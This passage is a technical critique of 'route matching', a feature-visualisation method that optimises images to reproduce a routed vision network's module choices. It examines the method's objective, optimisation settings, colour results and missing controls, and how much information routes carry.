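The figures for parameters used per patch count a module each time a patch passes through it. Counting each module only once gives 17 million for the top-1 version and 15 million for the top-2 version. Some of the top-2 version's modules are identity modules, which leave the vector unchanged and save computation. During training, the group adjusted a bias in the selection so that patches would skip about a quarter of the modules they could have used. They added no term to spread patches evenly over the modules, since they wanted to see what division of labour would develop by itself.

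Both versions have 11 routers, so the record of one photograph in the top-1 version contains 196 × 11 = 2156 choices. Each choice is among 18 options and carries at most 4.2 bits, so the whole record holds at most about 1.1 kilobytes, compared with about 150 kilobytes for the pixels. It actually holds less, because the top-1 version picks almost the same modules for every image before the sixth router. A small record can still determine a lot about the input. For text, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder that recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from a language model's expert choices alone, although the decoder had also learned what text is usually like from 100 million tokens.

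### The objective

Route matching starts with a normal run of the reference photograph $x_0$. Let $C_{s,t}$ be the module, or the pair of modules, that the router at step $s$ chose for patch $t$. For a new image $x$, the objective is

$$O_S(x) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{t} \sum_{i \in C_{s,t}} \rho_i^{(s,t)}(x)$$

The probabilities change with the image, but the sets $C_{s,t}$ stay as they were for the photograph. Suppose the photograph sent a patch to module 7, and the current image gives module 7 a probability of 0.2 and module 3 a probability of 0.6. The program adds module 7's 0.2 to the objective and adjusts the image to raise it, even though module 3 is currently more probable. $S$ determines how much of the route the objective includes. Cowsik and colleagues made one series of images for each photograph by increasing $S$ up to 10, and another by matching the choices at one step at a time.

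The gradient comes from the probabilities because the choices themselves have no gradient. Each probability depends on the patch's vector at step $s$, which in turn depends on all the modules the patch has visited and the other patches it has exchanged information with. The gradient for one patch's choice can therefore change pixels elsewhere in the image.

Holding $C_{s,t}$ fixed determines which probabilities enter the sum, but the program could still run the new image in two ways, and the paper's description fits both. It could force each patch through the recorded modules, so the later routers would receive vectors that the image might never produce on its own. Or it could let the image follow the route set by its own probabilities, so a wrong choice at step 2 would change what the router at step 3 receives. In either case, one could run the finished image normally and count how many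 of its choices match the photograph's. Cowsik's group reports which categories the network assigns to the finished images but not this count, so it is unclear how closely the routes match.

In the top-1 version, the early terms of the sum are also a problem if the router picks nearly the same modules for every photograph. The target at step 3, for example, would then be nearly the same for every photograph too. The program can still raise those probabilities, but any resulting pattern reflects the router's usual choices and has little to do with the reference image. The group found that the top-2 version gave more interesting low-level patterns before the sixth router, as one would expect if its early choices vary more.

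### From noise to a finished image

The optimisation then proceeds as follows:

1. Start from random noise, stored as Fourier coefficients. Convert these to pixels with the broadest waves weighted 112 times as heavily as the finest, mix the colour channels, and squash every value into the range from 0 to 1.
2. Jitter the image by 6 pixels, rotate it by up to 10 degrees and rescale it by up to 10%, all at random. Then apply a random colour shift and add random noise to each pixel.
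3. Run the transformed image through the network and add up the probabilities of the recorded modules.
4. Subtract a total-variation penalty with a weight of 0.01, computed over horizontal, vertical and diagonal neighbours.
5. Back-propagate to the Fourier coefficients and update them with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001.
6. Repeat this for 2048 steps while the variance of the pixel noise falls steadily from 1 to 0. The other settings stay constant.

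The colour shift and the pixel noise come from *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), which used optimisation to visualise features of vision transformers. Both are very strong here. The colour shift multiplies each channel by a random factor $e^{\sigma}$ and adds a random constant $\epsilon$, with $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$ drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation 1. Image values lie between 0 and 1, so in about a third of draws the added constant is larger in magnitude than the range from black to white. The colour shift stays this strong to the end of the run. The pixel noise fades, but its standard deviation is still 0.71 halfway through.

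The geometric transformations matter more for route matching than for maximising a channel, because every target belongs to a particular patch. Patches are 16 pixels wide, and a 10-degree rotation moves a point that is 100 pixels from the centre by about 17 pixels, so content that should match one patch's target can end up in the next patch. This favours large shapes over small details and makes positions near the edge of the image less exact. A route-matched image is therefore poor evidence of how precisely the choices encode position.

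### Why settled choices stop shaping the image

Take a router with only two modules and scores of 1.0 and 0.2. The probability of the first module is

$$\rho = \frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{1.0} + e^{0.2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.8}} \approx 0.69$$

The slope of the probability $\rho$ with respect to the first score is $\rho(1-\rho)$, as in a two-category classifier, and here it is about 0.21. If a small change to the image raises the score by 0.1, the probability rises by about 0.02. Once the first score leads by 4.6, the probability is 0.99 and the slope is about 0.01, so the same change to the score adds about 0.001. Other changes to the image then improve the objective more, and this choice has almost no further influence on the pixels.

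The slope is largest when a choice is roughly even and small at both extremes. A module with a probability of 0.01 has a slope of about 0.01, so the program makes slow progress on a choice that is badly wrong. This could matter at the start of a run, when noise may give many recorded modules a low probability.

Maximising the logarithm of each probability would change this. Its slope is $1-\rho$:

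| Probability of the recorded module | Slope of the probability | Slope of its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both objectives stop pushing on a choice once it is settled, but the logarithm pushes hardest on the choices furthest from the target. Cowsik and colleagues also mention using the raw score instead of the probability. The slope of that objective is always 1, so a choice would keep shaping the image long after the network had started choosing the recorded module.

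The difference between the two columns also bears on what the method maximises. The group describes it as maximising the probability that each patch follows its original path. If the routers drew each choice at random, the probability of an entire path would be the product of the probabilities of its choices, and its logarithm would be the sum of their logarithms. The objective sums the probabilities themselves, which would give the expected number of matching choices. For a patch with two choices to match, an image for which the routers give the recorded modules probabilities of 0.98 and 0.05 scores 1.03, while one for which they give 0.5 and 0.5 scores 1.00. But the chance of matching both choices is about 5% for the first image and 25% for the second. The objective can thus favour an image that makes some matches very likely and others very unlikely, even when another image is more likely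 to reproduce the whole path.

### Maximising a probability and reproducing it

If the photograph gave module 7 a probability of 0.69, an image that gives it 0.99 scores higher. The photograph is therefore usually not even a local maximum of the route-matching objective, whereas in feature inversion the reference image is always a perfect solution because its distance from its own activations is zero. Optimisation that started from the photograph would move away from it, towards an image for which the network chooses the same modules with higher probability.

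Part of this is intended, because the method is meant to show what the choices determine, and a choice is the same whether its probability was 0.69 or 0.99. But the image reproduces a choice as soon as the recorded module leads, and optimising further only exaggerates it. Rewarding a choice only until its module leads by a small margin would probably keep the result closer to ordinary images. One could also match the routers' probabilities by minimising their squared differences from the photograph's values. That would be feature inversion with the routers' outputs as the layer, and it would use more information than the route contains.

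The exaggeration also changes the computation, because the DNA scales each module's output by its probability. Suppose one entry of a patch's vector is 2 and the module would turn it into 6 at a probability of 1. With a probability of 0.69 the next router receives 4.76, and with 0.99 it receives 5.96. Two images can therefore follow the same route and still have different activations at every step.

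In the top-2 version, a nearly perfect score doesn't guarantee the right route. The objective adds the probabilities of both recorded modules, which can't sum to more than 1. If the first has 0.98, the second has 0.005 and some other module has 0.015, the sum is 0.985, but the network selects the other module instead of the second recorded one. The gradient does little to correct this because the sum is already close to its maximum. The bias that encourages skipping also affects which modules the network selects but not their probabilities, so the network may have skipped a step for the photograph by selecting an identity module, although another module had a higher probability. Route matching would then raise the identity module's probability above its level for the photograph.

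### The Bayesian reading

Cowsik and colleagues offer an interpretation of the gradient. If $\rho_i$ is the probability $P(i \mid x)$ of choice $i$ given the image $x$, Bayes' rule says that

$$\rho_i = P(i \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid i)\,P(i)}{P(x)}$$

Here $P(x)$ is how common the image is overall, $P(x \mid i)$ is how common it is among images that lead to choice $i$, and $P(i)$ is how often the choice occurs. Taking logarithms turns the fraction into a sum, and $P(i)$ drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the image:

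$$\nabla \log \rho_i = \nabla \log P(x \mid i) - \nabla \log P(x)$$

The gradient of any positive quantity is the quantity times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla \rho_i = \rho_i\,\big(\nabla \log P(x \mid i) - \nabla \log P(x)\big)$$

Each step therefore moves towards images more characteristic of choice $i$ than of images in general. The group concludes from this that the finished image is the one most likely to produce the recorded choices. That conclusion fits the formula, at least for a single choice. But they also describe the method as generating "other typical images that follow the same paths", which is a different claim.

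An example with a single number shows the difference. Let $x$ measure how blue an image is, and let a router have two modules, A and B, that are equally common. Suppose the images that go to A have an average blueness of 1 and those that go to B an average of −1, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}$$

The most typical image for A has a blueness of 1, and its probability of going to A is 0.88. At a blueness of 3 the probability is 0.998, but images that blue are only about a seventh as common among those that go to A. The probability keeps rising with $x$, so gradient ascent never stops at the typical image. At $x = 1$, $\nabla \log P(x \mid A)$ is zero because images for A are most common there. The whole gradient at that point comes from $-\nabla \log P(x)$, so the program makes the image bluer only because bluer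 images are rarer overall. The plain blue picture for the early gate in the two-path network may be an exaggeration of this kind. The photographs that activated that gate most were also blue, but they showed objects or scenes.

The formula also provides no information about what images normally look like. For any distribution $P(x)$, even one that consists mostly of noise, one can define $P(x \mid i)$ from it and the router's probabilities by Bayes' rule. The equation then holds exactly, and the difference between the two terms is always $\nabla \log \rho_i$, because whatever one assumed about images cancels out. The gradient depends on the router and the layers before it, not on whether the result looks like a photograph.

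The group itself questions whether $\rho_i$ is a probability at all. If the network always picks the module with the highest probability, a module given 0.69 in a two-module router is picked every time, so the true probability of that choice is 1. The routers were also trained only to help the whole network classify images well, not to estimate how often anything happens. And the optimisation starts from noise, which is unlike anything in the training data. The equation is still correct as algebra, but $\rho_i$ can't be read as a frequency among real images.

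To look for a typical image, one would have to add the missing term, $\log P(x)$, back to $\log \rho_i$. The sum is $\log P(x \mid i)$ plus a constant, and in the blueness example its maximum moves back to exactly 1. In practice, the image prior (the total-variation penalty and the Fourier weights) is a rough substitute for $P(x)$. It favours smooth images but contains no information about birds or peppers. A diffusion model would be a much closer substitute, but it could add details of its own.

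## What the images show at each depth: edges, textures, light and objects

Cowsik and colleagues interpret their route-matched images, from the first routing steps to the last, as a record of what the network computes at each stage. People have interpreted feature visualisations this way since DeepDream, and for ordinary networks the interpretation has held up fairly well.

### Convolutional networks

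DeepDream adds strokes and simple ornament to a photograph when it targets a low layer, and whole objects when it targets a high one. *Feature Visualization* found a similar progression in the channels of GoogLeNet, from edges to textures, patterns, parts of objects and finally objects. For example, one unit in the layer mixed4a produces four kinds of curvy shape, and one in mixed5a, five layers later, produces several types of ball.

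Part of this progression follows from the architecture. A filter in GoogLeNet's first layer covers 7 × 7 pixels, so its image can't contain a dog, whatever the network has learned. Images from deeper layers are more informative about what the network has learned, because units there could have kept responding to texture. Some do, such as the dog-fur unit, which is in the same layer as the curve unit.

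The training data determine which objects appear. The network behind Google's DeepDream pictures was trained mostly on photographs of animals, and it filled clouds with hybrids that Mordvintsev and colleagues gave names like "Pig-Snail" and "Camel-Bird". A GoogLeNet trained on photographs of places produced buildings instead, even when the starting image was pure noise.

### Vision transformers

*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* found that features in vision transformers follow the familiar order with depth, from edges and textures to parts and then objects. The design doesn't rule out a first-layer unit that responds to dogs, because attention spans the whole image from the first layer.

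Those images came from the 3072 activations in the middle of each layer's MLP. The team also tried the keys, queries and values, which are the vectors an attention layer uses to compare patches and mix their contents. These have only 768 entries, and maximising them produced mostly high-frequency noise that looked much the same in early and deep layers. The team attributes this to the network packing too many features into too few numbers.

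The team put each synthetic image next to the photographs that most activate the same feature, with a map of the patches responsible. The synthetic image for one feature in layer 5 looked like gravel. Its top photograph showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the map covered the pebbles but not the lizard. The photographs don't always support the obvious reading of the synthetic image. For one feature of a transformer trained with CLIP, the synthetic image showed a crowd of people, but the top photographs also showed many copies of other things. The feature seems to respond to repetition rather than to people.

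Later checks used natural images, so an image prior can't have produced the order of features they found. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) automatically labelled neurons in four vision transformers. For each neuron, they took the photographs that activate it most and used CLIP to pick the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000. Colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. In one model's first layer, 19 neurons were labelled "green". Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones. ResNet50 had the same general order, with more textures in the middle layers.

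These labels are rough. The group kept only neurons whose label scored above the average for their layer, about 320 of 768, and a single word can't describe something like a curve at a particular angle. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers instead annotated 6600 sparse-autoencoder features by hand, from all layers of three transformers, and again found a shift from colours and lines to objects. One early feature responded to an L-shaped corner only when the corner lined up with the patch grid, so position matters at this stage, which the word "edge" doesn't capture.

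Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some responded to the space between two objects, or to vanishing points. An image optimised for a feature that responds to the space between objects would probably contain two objects, so a viewer could easily mistake the feature for an object detector.

The depth of a feature can also change during training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed sparse-autoencoder features across layers and training time. They found that features move between layers mostly early in training, and more often towards the input than away from it. A feature's final layer therefore doesn't depend only on its complexity.

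### Adding one routing step at a time

For the distributed neural architecture, Cowsik's group made a series of images from each of three photographs. Each image was optimised to match the routers' choices up to step $S$, with $S$ increasing to 10 over the series. The images contain textures and edges when $S$ is 1 to 3, and patches of light and dark when it is 4 to 6. An object suddenly appears at $S = 7$, and the details improve up to $S = 10$, including the arrangement of an animal's parts.

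This series begins and ends like the progression in other networks, but none of the studies of convolutional networks and transformers above describes a middle stage of light and dark between textures and objects.

Steps differ slightly from layers because patches can return to a module or, in the top-2 version, skip modules. So some patches will have had less processing than their neighbours by step 7.

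The network classified the final images as follows:

| Photograph | Final image | Network's first guess | Rest of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow bell peppers | Three pink peppers | Spotlight (0.48) | Matchstick, candle, car mirror, snowmobile |
| Humming bird | A bird with a grassy background | Humming bird (0.55) | All birds |
| Black Welsh springer spaniel | A white dog | Papillon (0.44) | All dog breeds |

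The bird and the dog are impressive, given that the record of choices for a photograph holds at most about two kilobytes in the top-2 version. The papillon is a small dog breed with a mostly white coat, so the change of colour may have contributed to that guess. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and an image that looks at all like a dog tends to raise the scores of many of them together, so five breeds in the top five are not five separate successes.

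The group gives no probabilities for the original photographs, so it is hard to tell whether 0.55 is high. During training, they often combined two photographs and their labels (techniques called MixUp and CutMix). This tends to keep a network's probabilities moderate, so a photograph of a real hummingbird might not score much higher.

### Peppers that the network calls a spotlight

Cowsik and colleagues cite the three reconstructed peppers as evidence that the choices encode where objects are, what type they are and where the background begins. But the network whose choices provided the target classified the image as a spotlight, and none of its top five classes was a vegetable. Spotlights, matchsticks and candles are bright objects often photographed against the dark, so the network may have been responding to glowing shapes or exaggerated highlights.

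A viewer who has just seen a photograph of three peppers will readily see peppers in three rounded shapes of about the right size and position. Without the photograph and caption, the same viewer might have guessed balloons or recognised nothing. One could test this by asking people who haven't seen the photograph to name the object in the optimised image, as in the part of the VITAL study where participants described images without labels.

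The network's answer isn't necessarily the better one. The optimisation may have matched the route poorly, so the image may not be a fair test of what the route contains. Even a good match may not determine the category, because the network classifies an average of the final patch vectors, and the same modules can produce different vectors. Or the shapes may be good enough and the pink colour may be the problem. An easy check would be to recolour the image yellow and classify it again. If the answer changed to "bell pepper", that would show that colour affects the classification, but not whether it affects the routing.

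The group describes the final images as semantically similar to the originals. The network's classifications support this for the bird and the dog, but not for the peppers, the only image that isn't of an animal. The group mentions in a footnote that their models are especially sensitive to details in pictures of animals and nature, which are common in ImageNet. The result for the peppers may therefore be more typical of what would happen with furniture, tools and vehicles.

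### The jump at step 7

Cowsik and colleagues interpret the sudden appearance of the object as the point where the network starts to collect information from earlier steps and classify the image. A more mundane explanation is that the early routers aren't very selective.

A router adds no information to the target if it sends every patch of every image to the same module, whatever that module computes, but it can add three bits per patch, or 588 bits per image, if it divides the patches evenly among eight modules. In the top-1 version, the choices before the sixth router are nearly independent of the input, so the route-matched images lack the early textures and edges. Yet the group describes its models as competitive with an ordinary vision transformer at classifying photographs, so the early modules must process edges and textures in some form. The route-matched images don't show this processing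 because the target doesn't include the modules' activations.

The images therefore show what the routers' choices at each step depend on, which can differ from what the network has computed by that step. For example, the activations could contain information about the object at step 5 that starts to affect the choices only at step 7.

Both versions of the network show the jump at step 7. In both, the choices also become more varied towards the output. The group measures this variety from the number of patches $c_i$ that a router sends to each module $i$:

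$$\frac{\left(\sum_i c_i^2\right)^{3/2}}{\sum_i c_i^3}$$

The result is 1 if one module receives every patch and $\sqrt{m}$ if $m$ modules share them equally. It doesn't separate differences between images from differences within them. A router that always sent the middle of the picture to one module and the border to another would score about 1.4 if the two areas were equal, even though its choices didn't depend on what the picture showed.

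A better test would be to train a simple classifier on the activations after each step and measure how well it predicts the category. If its accuracy rose steadily from step 3 onwards while the images changed abruptly at step 7, the abrupt change would reflect a change in the routers, not in the network's processing as a whole.

The main series is also cumulative, which makes it hard to tell what each step contributes. At $S = 10$ the image has to match the early routers as well as the last one, so a texture in it may be there because of step 2. In the appendix, the group compares these images with others that match only a single step. The two sets look different, and the group concludes that the last routers don't respond to everything in the cumulative images. The single-step images are better evidence of what a given router depends on, although the gradient still passes through all the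 modules before it.

Some of the refinement from step 7 to step 10 could be variation between runs, since the program draws new random transformations and noise throughout. Repeating the optimisation several times for the same $S$ would show how large that variation is.

The patches of light and dark at steps 4 to 6 might come partly from the image prior, which gives extra weight to broad waves and so makes the random starting image look like clouds. But the images for steps 4 to 6 also have to match the choices at steps 1 to 3, which had produced textures and edges. The additional choices probably changed something, plausibly the brightness.

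### Colour

In the optimised images, the peppers changed from yellow to pink and the dog from black to white. The group takes this to show that the network makes its choices "on the basis of specifically semantic boundaries". They argue that if the choices depended on colour, optimising an image to match them should have reproduced the original colours.

This argument is weak because the optimisation was not free to use colour. At every step, the program multiplied each colour channel by a random factor and added a random constant before passing the image to the network. If a yellow pepper has a blue value of 0.1 and a pink one has 0.7, the added constant, which has a standard deviation of 1, will alone make a shifted yellow pepper bluer than a shifted pink one about a third of the time. So even if the routers distinguish yellow from pink in ordinary photographs, they can provide only a weak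 and noisy push towards yellow.

The colour shift comes from *Plug-In Inversion* (2022), which attributes the unnatural colours of its images to the shift and conjectures that it favours recognisable content over realistic colour. Cowsik's group used a stronger version than the one in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, where the factor stays between 0.37 and 2.7 and the constant between −1 and 1.

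The way the program stores colours also makes the original colours harder to recover. For each wave, it adjusts three numbers, which roughly control light against dark, red against blue, and green against magenta. Changing the first number alters the image 3.6 times as much as the same change to the second, and 7.5 times as much as the same change to the third. Because Adam changes all three by similar amounts at each step, brightness differences develop much faster than hue differences.

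The dog is harder to explain this way. The colour shift hides the overall tint, but it applies the same positive random factor and the same constant across the whole image, so a dog that is darker than the grass behind it stays darker. If the black dog was darker than its surroundings and the white one is lighter, the choices probably don't depend much on that difference, or else the run ended at one of the objective's lower peaks.

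Even if the network's choices don't depend on whether a dog is black or white, they may not necessarily follow semantic boundaries. During training, the group randomly varied the photographs' brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 30%. They also applied AutoAugment, whose standard recipe for ImageNet sometimes inverts an image's colours, turning black dogs white. A network can learn to ignore such changes even if its choices are unrelated to the kind of object shown. This would be a real property of the network, not an effect of the optimiser. However, the 30% variation doesn't change hue, so it wouldn't by itself teach the network to treat yellow and pink alike.

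Another result in the same paper suggests that colour does affect some choices. When the group matched only the choices made for one set of patches from a photograph of a white dog, without giving the program any of the original pixels, the resulting image still recovered the dog's white colour.

The question can be settled without optimisation. One could make two edited copies of the original photograph, one with the peppers turned pink and one with yellow apples in their place, then run both through the network and count how many choices change from the original. If the choices are semantic, the apples should change more of them than the pink does.

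A few images are weak evidence that part of a network responds to a particular kind of object. Tangtartharakul and Storrs first examined the experts in their vision models with photographs from only ten categories, and one expert seemed to be selective for deer. They then tried 26,107 photographs of 1854 kinds of object and found that this expert was selective for grainy images with a lot of fine detail, which the deer photographs also had.

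### Missing controls

Cowsik's group compared the top-1 version with the top-2 version, and single steps with cumulative ones. They also examined a DNA with random weights, but only to see which patches take the same route, and they report no route-matched images from it. Patches on the same route looked almost identical in the random network, whereas in the trained network they could share something more abstract, such as lying on an edge.

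Untrained networks can give surprisingly good reconstructions. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) reconstructed images from the activations of the classifier VGG-19, first with its trained weights and then with random ones. They used no image prior, and the random network gave the better reconstructions. These were nearly photographic from all of its convolutional and pooling layers, and still showed a rough outline from the first two fully connected layers. With the trained weights, reconstructions from the last pooling layer rarely showed even an outline.

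For each layer, He and colleagues sampled several sets of random weights and kept the set that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey. This selection helped their results, but in a test on another picture, random weights chosen without it also matched their target more closely than the trained weights did. This makes sense because a classifier learns to discard details that don't help it distinguish categories, while a random layer with enough outputs mixes up the pixels but loses little information.

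A route contains much less information than a layer's activations, so the result may not carry over to route matching. But a random router also tends to send similar patches to the same module, and the arrangement of 196 patches among the modules might be enough to outline a bird. If a random DNA produced a recognisable hummingbird, the trained network's image would be poor evidence that its routers had learned anything about birds. If the random DNA produced only textures, the group's interpretation would be much stronger.

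Another control would keep the trained network but shuffle the recorded routes among the patches of the pepper photograph, so that the target uses each module as often as before but in the wrong places. Any rounded, glossy shapes that remained would have to come from the overall mix of modules, the network's general tendencies or the image prior. One could also optimise an image to match the route of a different photograph and test whether people can tell which photograph each result belongs to.

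The simplest control is to remove the routing terms and see what the image prior produces alone. The first image in each series ($S = 0$) probably already matches the first router's choices, because the network has eleven routers and the steps in the caption run from 0 to 10. However, the group's formula seems to make this image the control, because the sum starts at step 1 and is therefore empty for $S = 0$.

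All of these comparisons would need more than three photographs, and the appendix only repeats two of the same three. Computing time is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* reports that 400 optimisation steps took at most 90 seconds on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, the 2048 steps for a route-matched image would take about eight minutes, and a few hundred images would take a couple of days. The network could then classify the images automatically, which would show how often route matching recovers the right category and whether it fails more often for objects than for animals.

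## What a route reveals about the input and what it leaves out

### How much the routes can record

For each photograph, the top-1 DNA makes 2156 choices, each from 18 modules. Together these choices carry at most about 9000 bits. The photograph's pixels take 1.2 million bits, 134 times as many, so a great many different images must share the same routes.

Both figures are upper limits. Photographs compress well because neighbouring pixels are similar, and the routes hold less than 9000 bits because routers pick some modules far more often than others. The average information in a choice is its entropy,

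$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is how often the router picks module $i$. A router that divides patches equally among four modules provides 2 bits per choice. If it sends 97% of them to one module and 1% to each of the others, it provides only 0.24 bits, because anyone could guess the choice nearly every time. The first five routers of the top-1 DNA pick almost the same modules for every image, and the other six can provide at most about 4900 bits.

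Later choices also depend partly on earlier ones, so it is better to count whole routes. Cowsik and colleagues found that route frequencies follow a power law, with a few routes very common and most rare. Suppose there are 1000 routes, and a route's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. A patch's route then carries 7.5 bits on average, compared with 10 if all the routes were equally common and 46 if all 11 choices were free and even. With a million routes the average is 13.4 bits. The total for 196 patches would be 1500 to 2600 bits, and less in practice, because neighbouring patches of sky or grass often take the same route. Route frequencies also follow a power law in a DNA with random weights, so the unevenness doesn't require training.

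A few hundred bytes can't specify every pixel, but they are enough to specify an object's category, position and rough outline. Naming one of 1000 categories takes only 10 bits.

Measuring the entropy of routes directly is difficult. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) reports 22.2 bits per token, out of a possible 96, for a language model with 24 layers of 16 experts, counting only the top expert at each layer. But the sample had 7.18 million tokens, and a sample of that size can't give an estimate above 22.8 bits, which is the result if every token takes a different route. The tokens took 6.26 million different routes, so the estimate mostly reflects the size of the sample, and the true entropy could be much higher. Any sample of seven million tokens would also occupy only a tiny fraction of the $10^{29}$ possible routes, a result the paper stresses.

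In a more informative experiment, they trained a variant in which several layers share a router, found its most common routes early in training, and then allowed it to use only those. The model averaged 48.7% on a set of language tasks when it could use any route, 48.9% with 500 routes, and 46.2% with 10. Much of the variety in routes seems to make little difference to what that model can do.

### Patches that share a route

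Cowsik's group recorded the route of every patch in ImageNet's validation photographs and displayed 60 random patches from each of four routes in the top-1 DNA. Patches on the fifth most common route contained edges, and those on the 15th were areas of flat colour. Patches on the 775th showed parts of brass instruments, and those on the 941st showed puzzle pieces. The common routes seem to group patches from all sorts of photographs by simple appearance, and the rare ones by subject.

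The group chose the patches at random but not the four routes, and it doesn't say how many routes have such an obvious theme. One photograph can supply up to 196 patches, so 60 pieces of brass may come from only a few photographs. Attention also mixes information between patches, so a patch may take the "brass" route because it lies in a photograph of a trombone, whatever its own pixels look like. Pasting a shiny patch from a trombone into a photograph of a kettle, and checking whether its route changes, would help to separate the effect of the patch's own pixels from that of the surrounding photograph.

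Some grouping of this kind is bound to happen in any network whose routers are linear. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that a linear router multiplies each vector by a matrix $R$. For two vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$, the scores differ by

$$Rh_1 - Rh_2 = R(h_1 - h_2)$$

which is small when the vectors are close. Similar vectors therefore usually go to the same experts, except where two experts have nearly equal scores. Wang's group confirmed the relationship between vectors and scores in five language models. It doesn't hold in reverse, since quite different vectors can also get similar scores.

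The DNA's routers are linear, so patches may share a route just because the network represents them similarly. This would also explain why a randomly initialised DNA groups patches. Cowsik and colleagues initialised their networks in a way that preserves similarities between inputs from step to step, so patches that look alike still have similar vectors when they reach the later routers. They conclude that training replaced superficial similarity with a more meaningful kind, because patches that shared a route looked almost identical in the random network but not in the trained one.

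That is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the trained examples come from the top-1 version and the random ones from the top-2 version. A router in the top-2 version picks one of 276 possible pairs from 24 modules, while one in the top-1 version has only 18 options, so patches must have much more in common to share a route in the top-2 version. Some of the extra similarity in the random network may come from this finer sorting.

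In the trained top-2 version, the route also records how often a patch skipped a module. Patches that skipped little mostly contained textures and boundaries, and those that skipped a lot were visually flat. Whole photographs showed the same pattern. The 1% with the least skipping were full of texture, while the 1% with the most were simple and had no clear object. The group interprets this as the network using its extra computation to work on segmenting busy images, but a network that just processed textured patches for longer would produce the same pattern.

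### Reconstructing an image from one group of patches

Cowsik's group also made images from only part of a photograph's routes. They put patches that take the same route into one group, $T$, and optimised the whole image to match the choices for that group alone:

$$O^T(x) = \sum_{s=1}^{10}\ \sum_{t \in T}\ \sum_{i \in C_{s,t}} \rho_i^{(s,t)}(x)$$

As before, $C_{s,t}$ is what the router at step $s$ chose for patch $t$ of the original photograph. The group ran this in two ways. In one, the program generated the entire image. In the other, it was given the original pixels of the patches in $T$ and generated only the rest.

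Without the original pixels, the images recovered general properties such as the whiteness of a dog, the texture of cloth or a cloudy sky, but little specific detail. Supplying some of the original pixels made the rest of the image much more detailed. For example, the inside of a hummingbird appeared when the program had the patches along its outline, and colour spread across a shirt when the program had part of it.

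These experiments can show whether a patch's choices depend on other parts of the picture. If they depended only on the patch's own pixels, matching them would not lead the program to draw a bird anywhere else. In the DNA, other patches can affect a patch's choices only through attention, which works only between patches in the same module at the same step. The first module processes all the patches together, and in the top-1 version most patches probably stay together for several more steps, because the early routers' choices hardly vary. The patches on the outline therefore have plenty of opportunity to pick up information about the inside of the bird.

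The optimiser can also spread content without attention. The total-variation penalty pulls each pixel towards its neighbours. In a row of five pixels whose ends are fixed at 0.8, the penalty alone would set the middle three to 0.8. The Fourier parametrisation favours broad waves, so a change that improves the match in $T$ also tints the surrounding patches. And if the group used the same random rotations and shifts as for full images, pixels from just outside $T$ would sometimes have moved into it. Any of these could have spread the colour across the shirt. A wing or an eye well inside the outline would be much better evidence that the outline's routing depends on the interior, because smoothing can't produce one.

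Even then, the supplied pixels may matter more than the routes. A viewer can already recognise a hummingbird from its outline, so almost any feathery filling may look like a bird. To separate the two contributions, one could supply the same pixels and either remove the routing target or replace it with the choices for a different photograph, but the group reports neither control. If the bird's interior still appeared in these tests, the routes would account for little of it.

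They hypothesise that the network's choices are largely related to object segmentation, i.e. dividing the picture into separate objects. Their main evidence is that the reconstruction showed only the object that the group of patches belonged to, such as the hummingbird without the sky, or the shirt without the dog below it. However, in their captions they describe the results for boundary patches as the object together with "some background", which makes sense because patches on a boundary contain pieces of both.

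The coloured maps of routes in the same paper give the hypothesis some support. Some routes cover mostly the object, some the background and some the boundary between them. But objects usually differ from their surroundings in colour and texture, so routes that depended only on local appearance would often follow the same outlines. Even the random DNA, which groups patches that look nearly identical, might separate a bird from a clear sky. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a spotted dog on a spotted blanket, or for a person whose shirt and trousers look nothing alike. Photographs with hand-drawn outlines of every object already exist, and the group could have measured how well the routes match those outlines.

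### Recovering text from expert choices

The evidence that routes can identify the input is much stronger for text. Nuriyev and Kulp used gpt-oss-20b, a language model with 24 layers that sends each token to four of 32 experts per layer. They trained two decoders on its expert choices for 100 million tokens of web text, in passages of 32 tokens, and tested them on another 10 million.

| Decoder | Correct token first | Correct token in top ten |
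|---|---|---|
| Small network that decodes each token separately | 63.1% | 84.3% |
| Transformer that decodes the whole passage | 91.2% | 94.8% |

Unlike the small network, the transformer can use the routes of later tokens and what it has learned about which words tend to occur together. A later token's route may contain clues about an earlier token because attention in gpt-oss-20b carries information from each token to later ones. Knowing which words tend to occur together lets the transformer fill a gap in a sentence from context. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

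The result is less surprising given that a token's route can hold far more information than is needed to identify the token. Each layer's choice has 35,960 possible outcomes, so a route through 24 layers holds at most 363 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated each layer's entropy separately, and the estimates add up to 206 bits. The true figure is lower because the layers' choices are related, but picking one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits. In the top-1 DNA, by contrast, a patch's route holds at most 46 bits, while its pixels take 6144. The success with text therefore gives little reason to expect that anyone could recover a photograph in detail from its routes.

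Like the networks that learned to invert a classifier's activations, these decoders rely on what they learned from their training data. If a pepper's routes were the same whether it was yellow or pink, a decoder trained on photographs would draw it yellow and usually be right. In route matching, both colours would match the target equally well, so the colour in the resulting image would depend on the starting noise and the random transformations.

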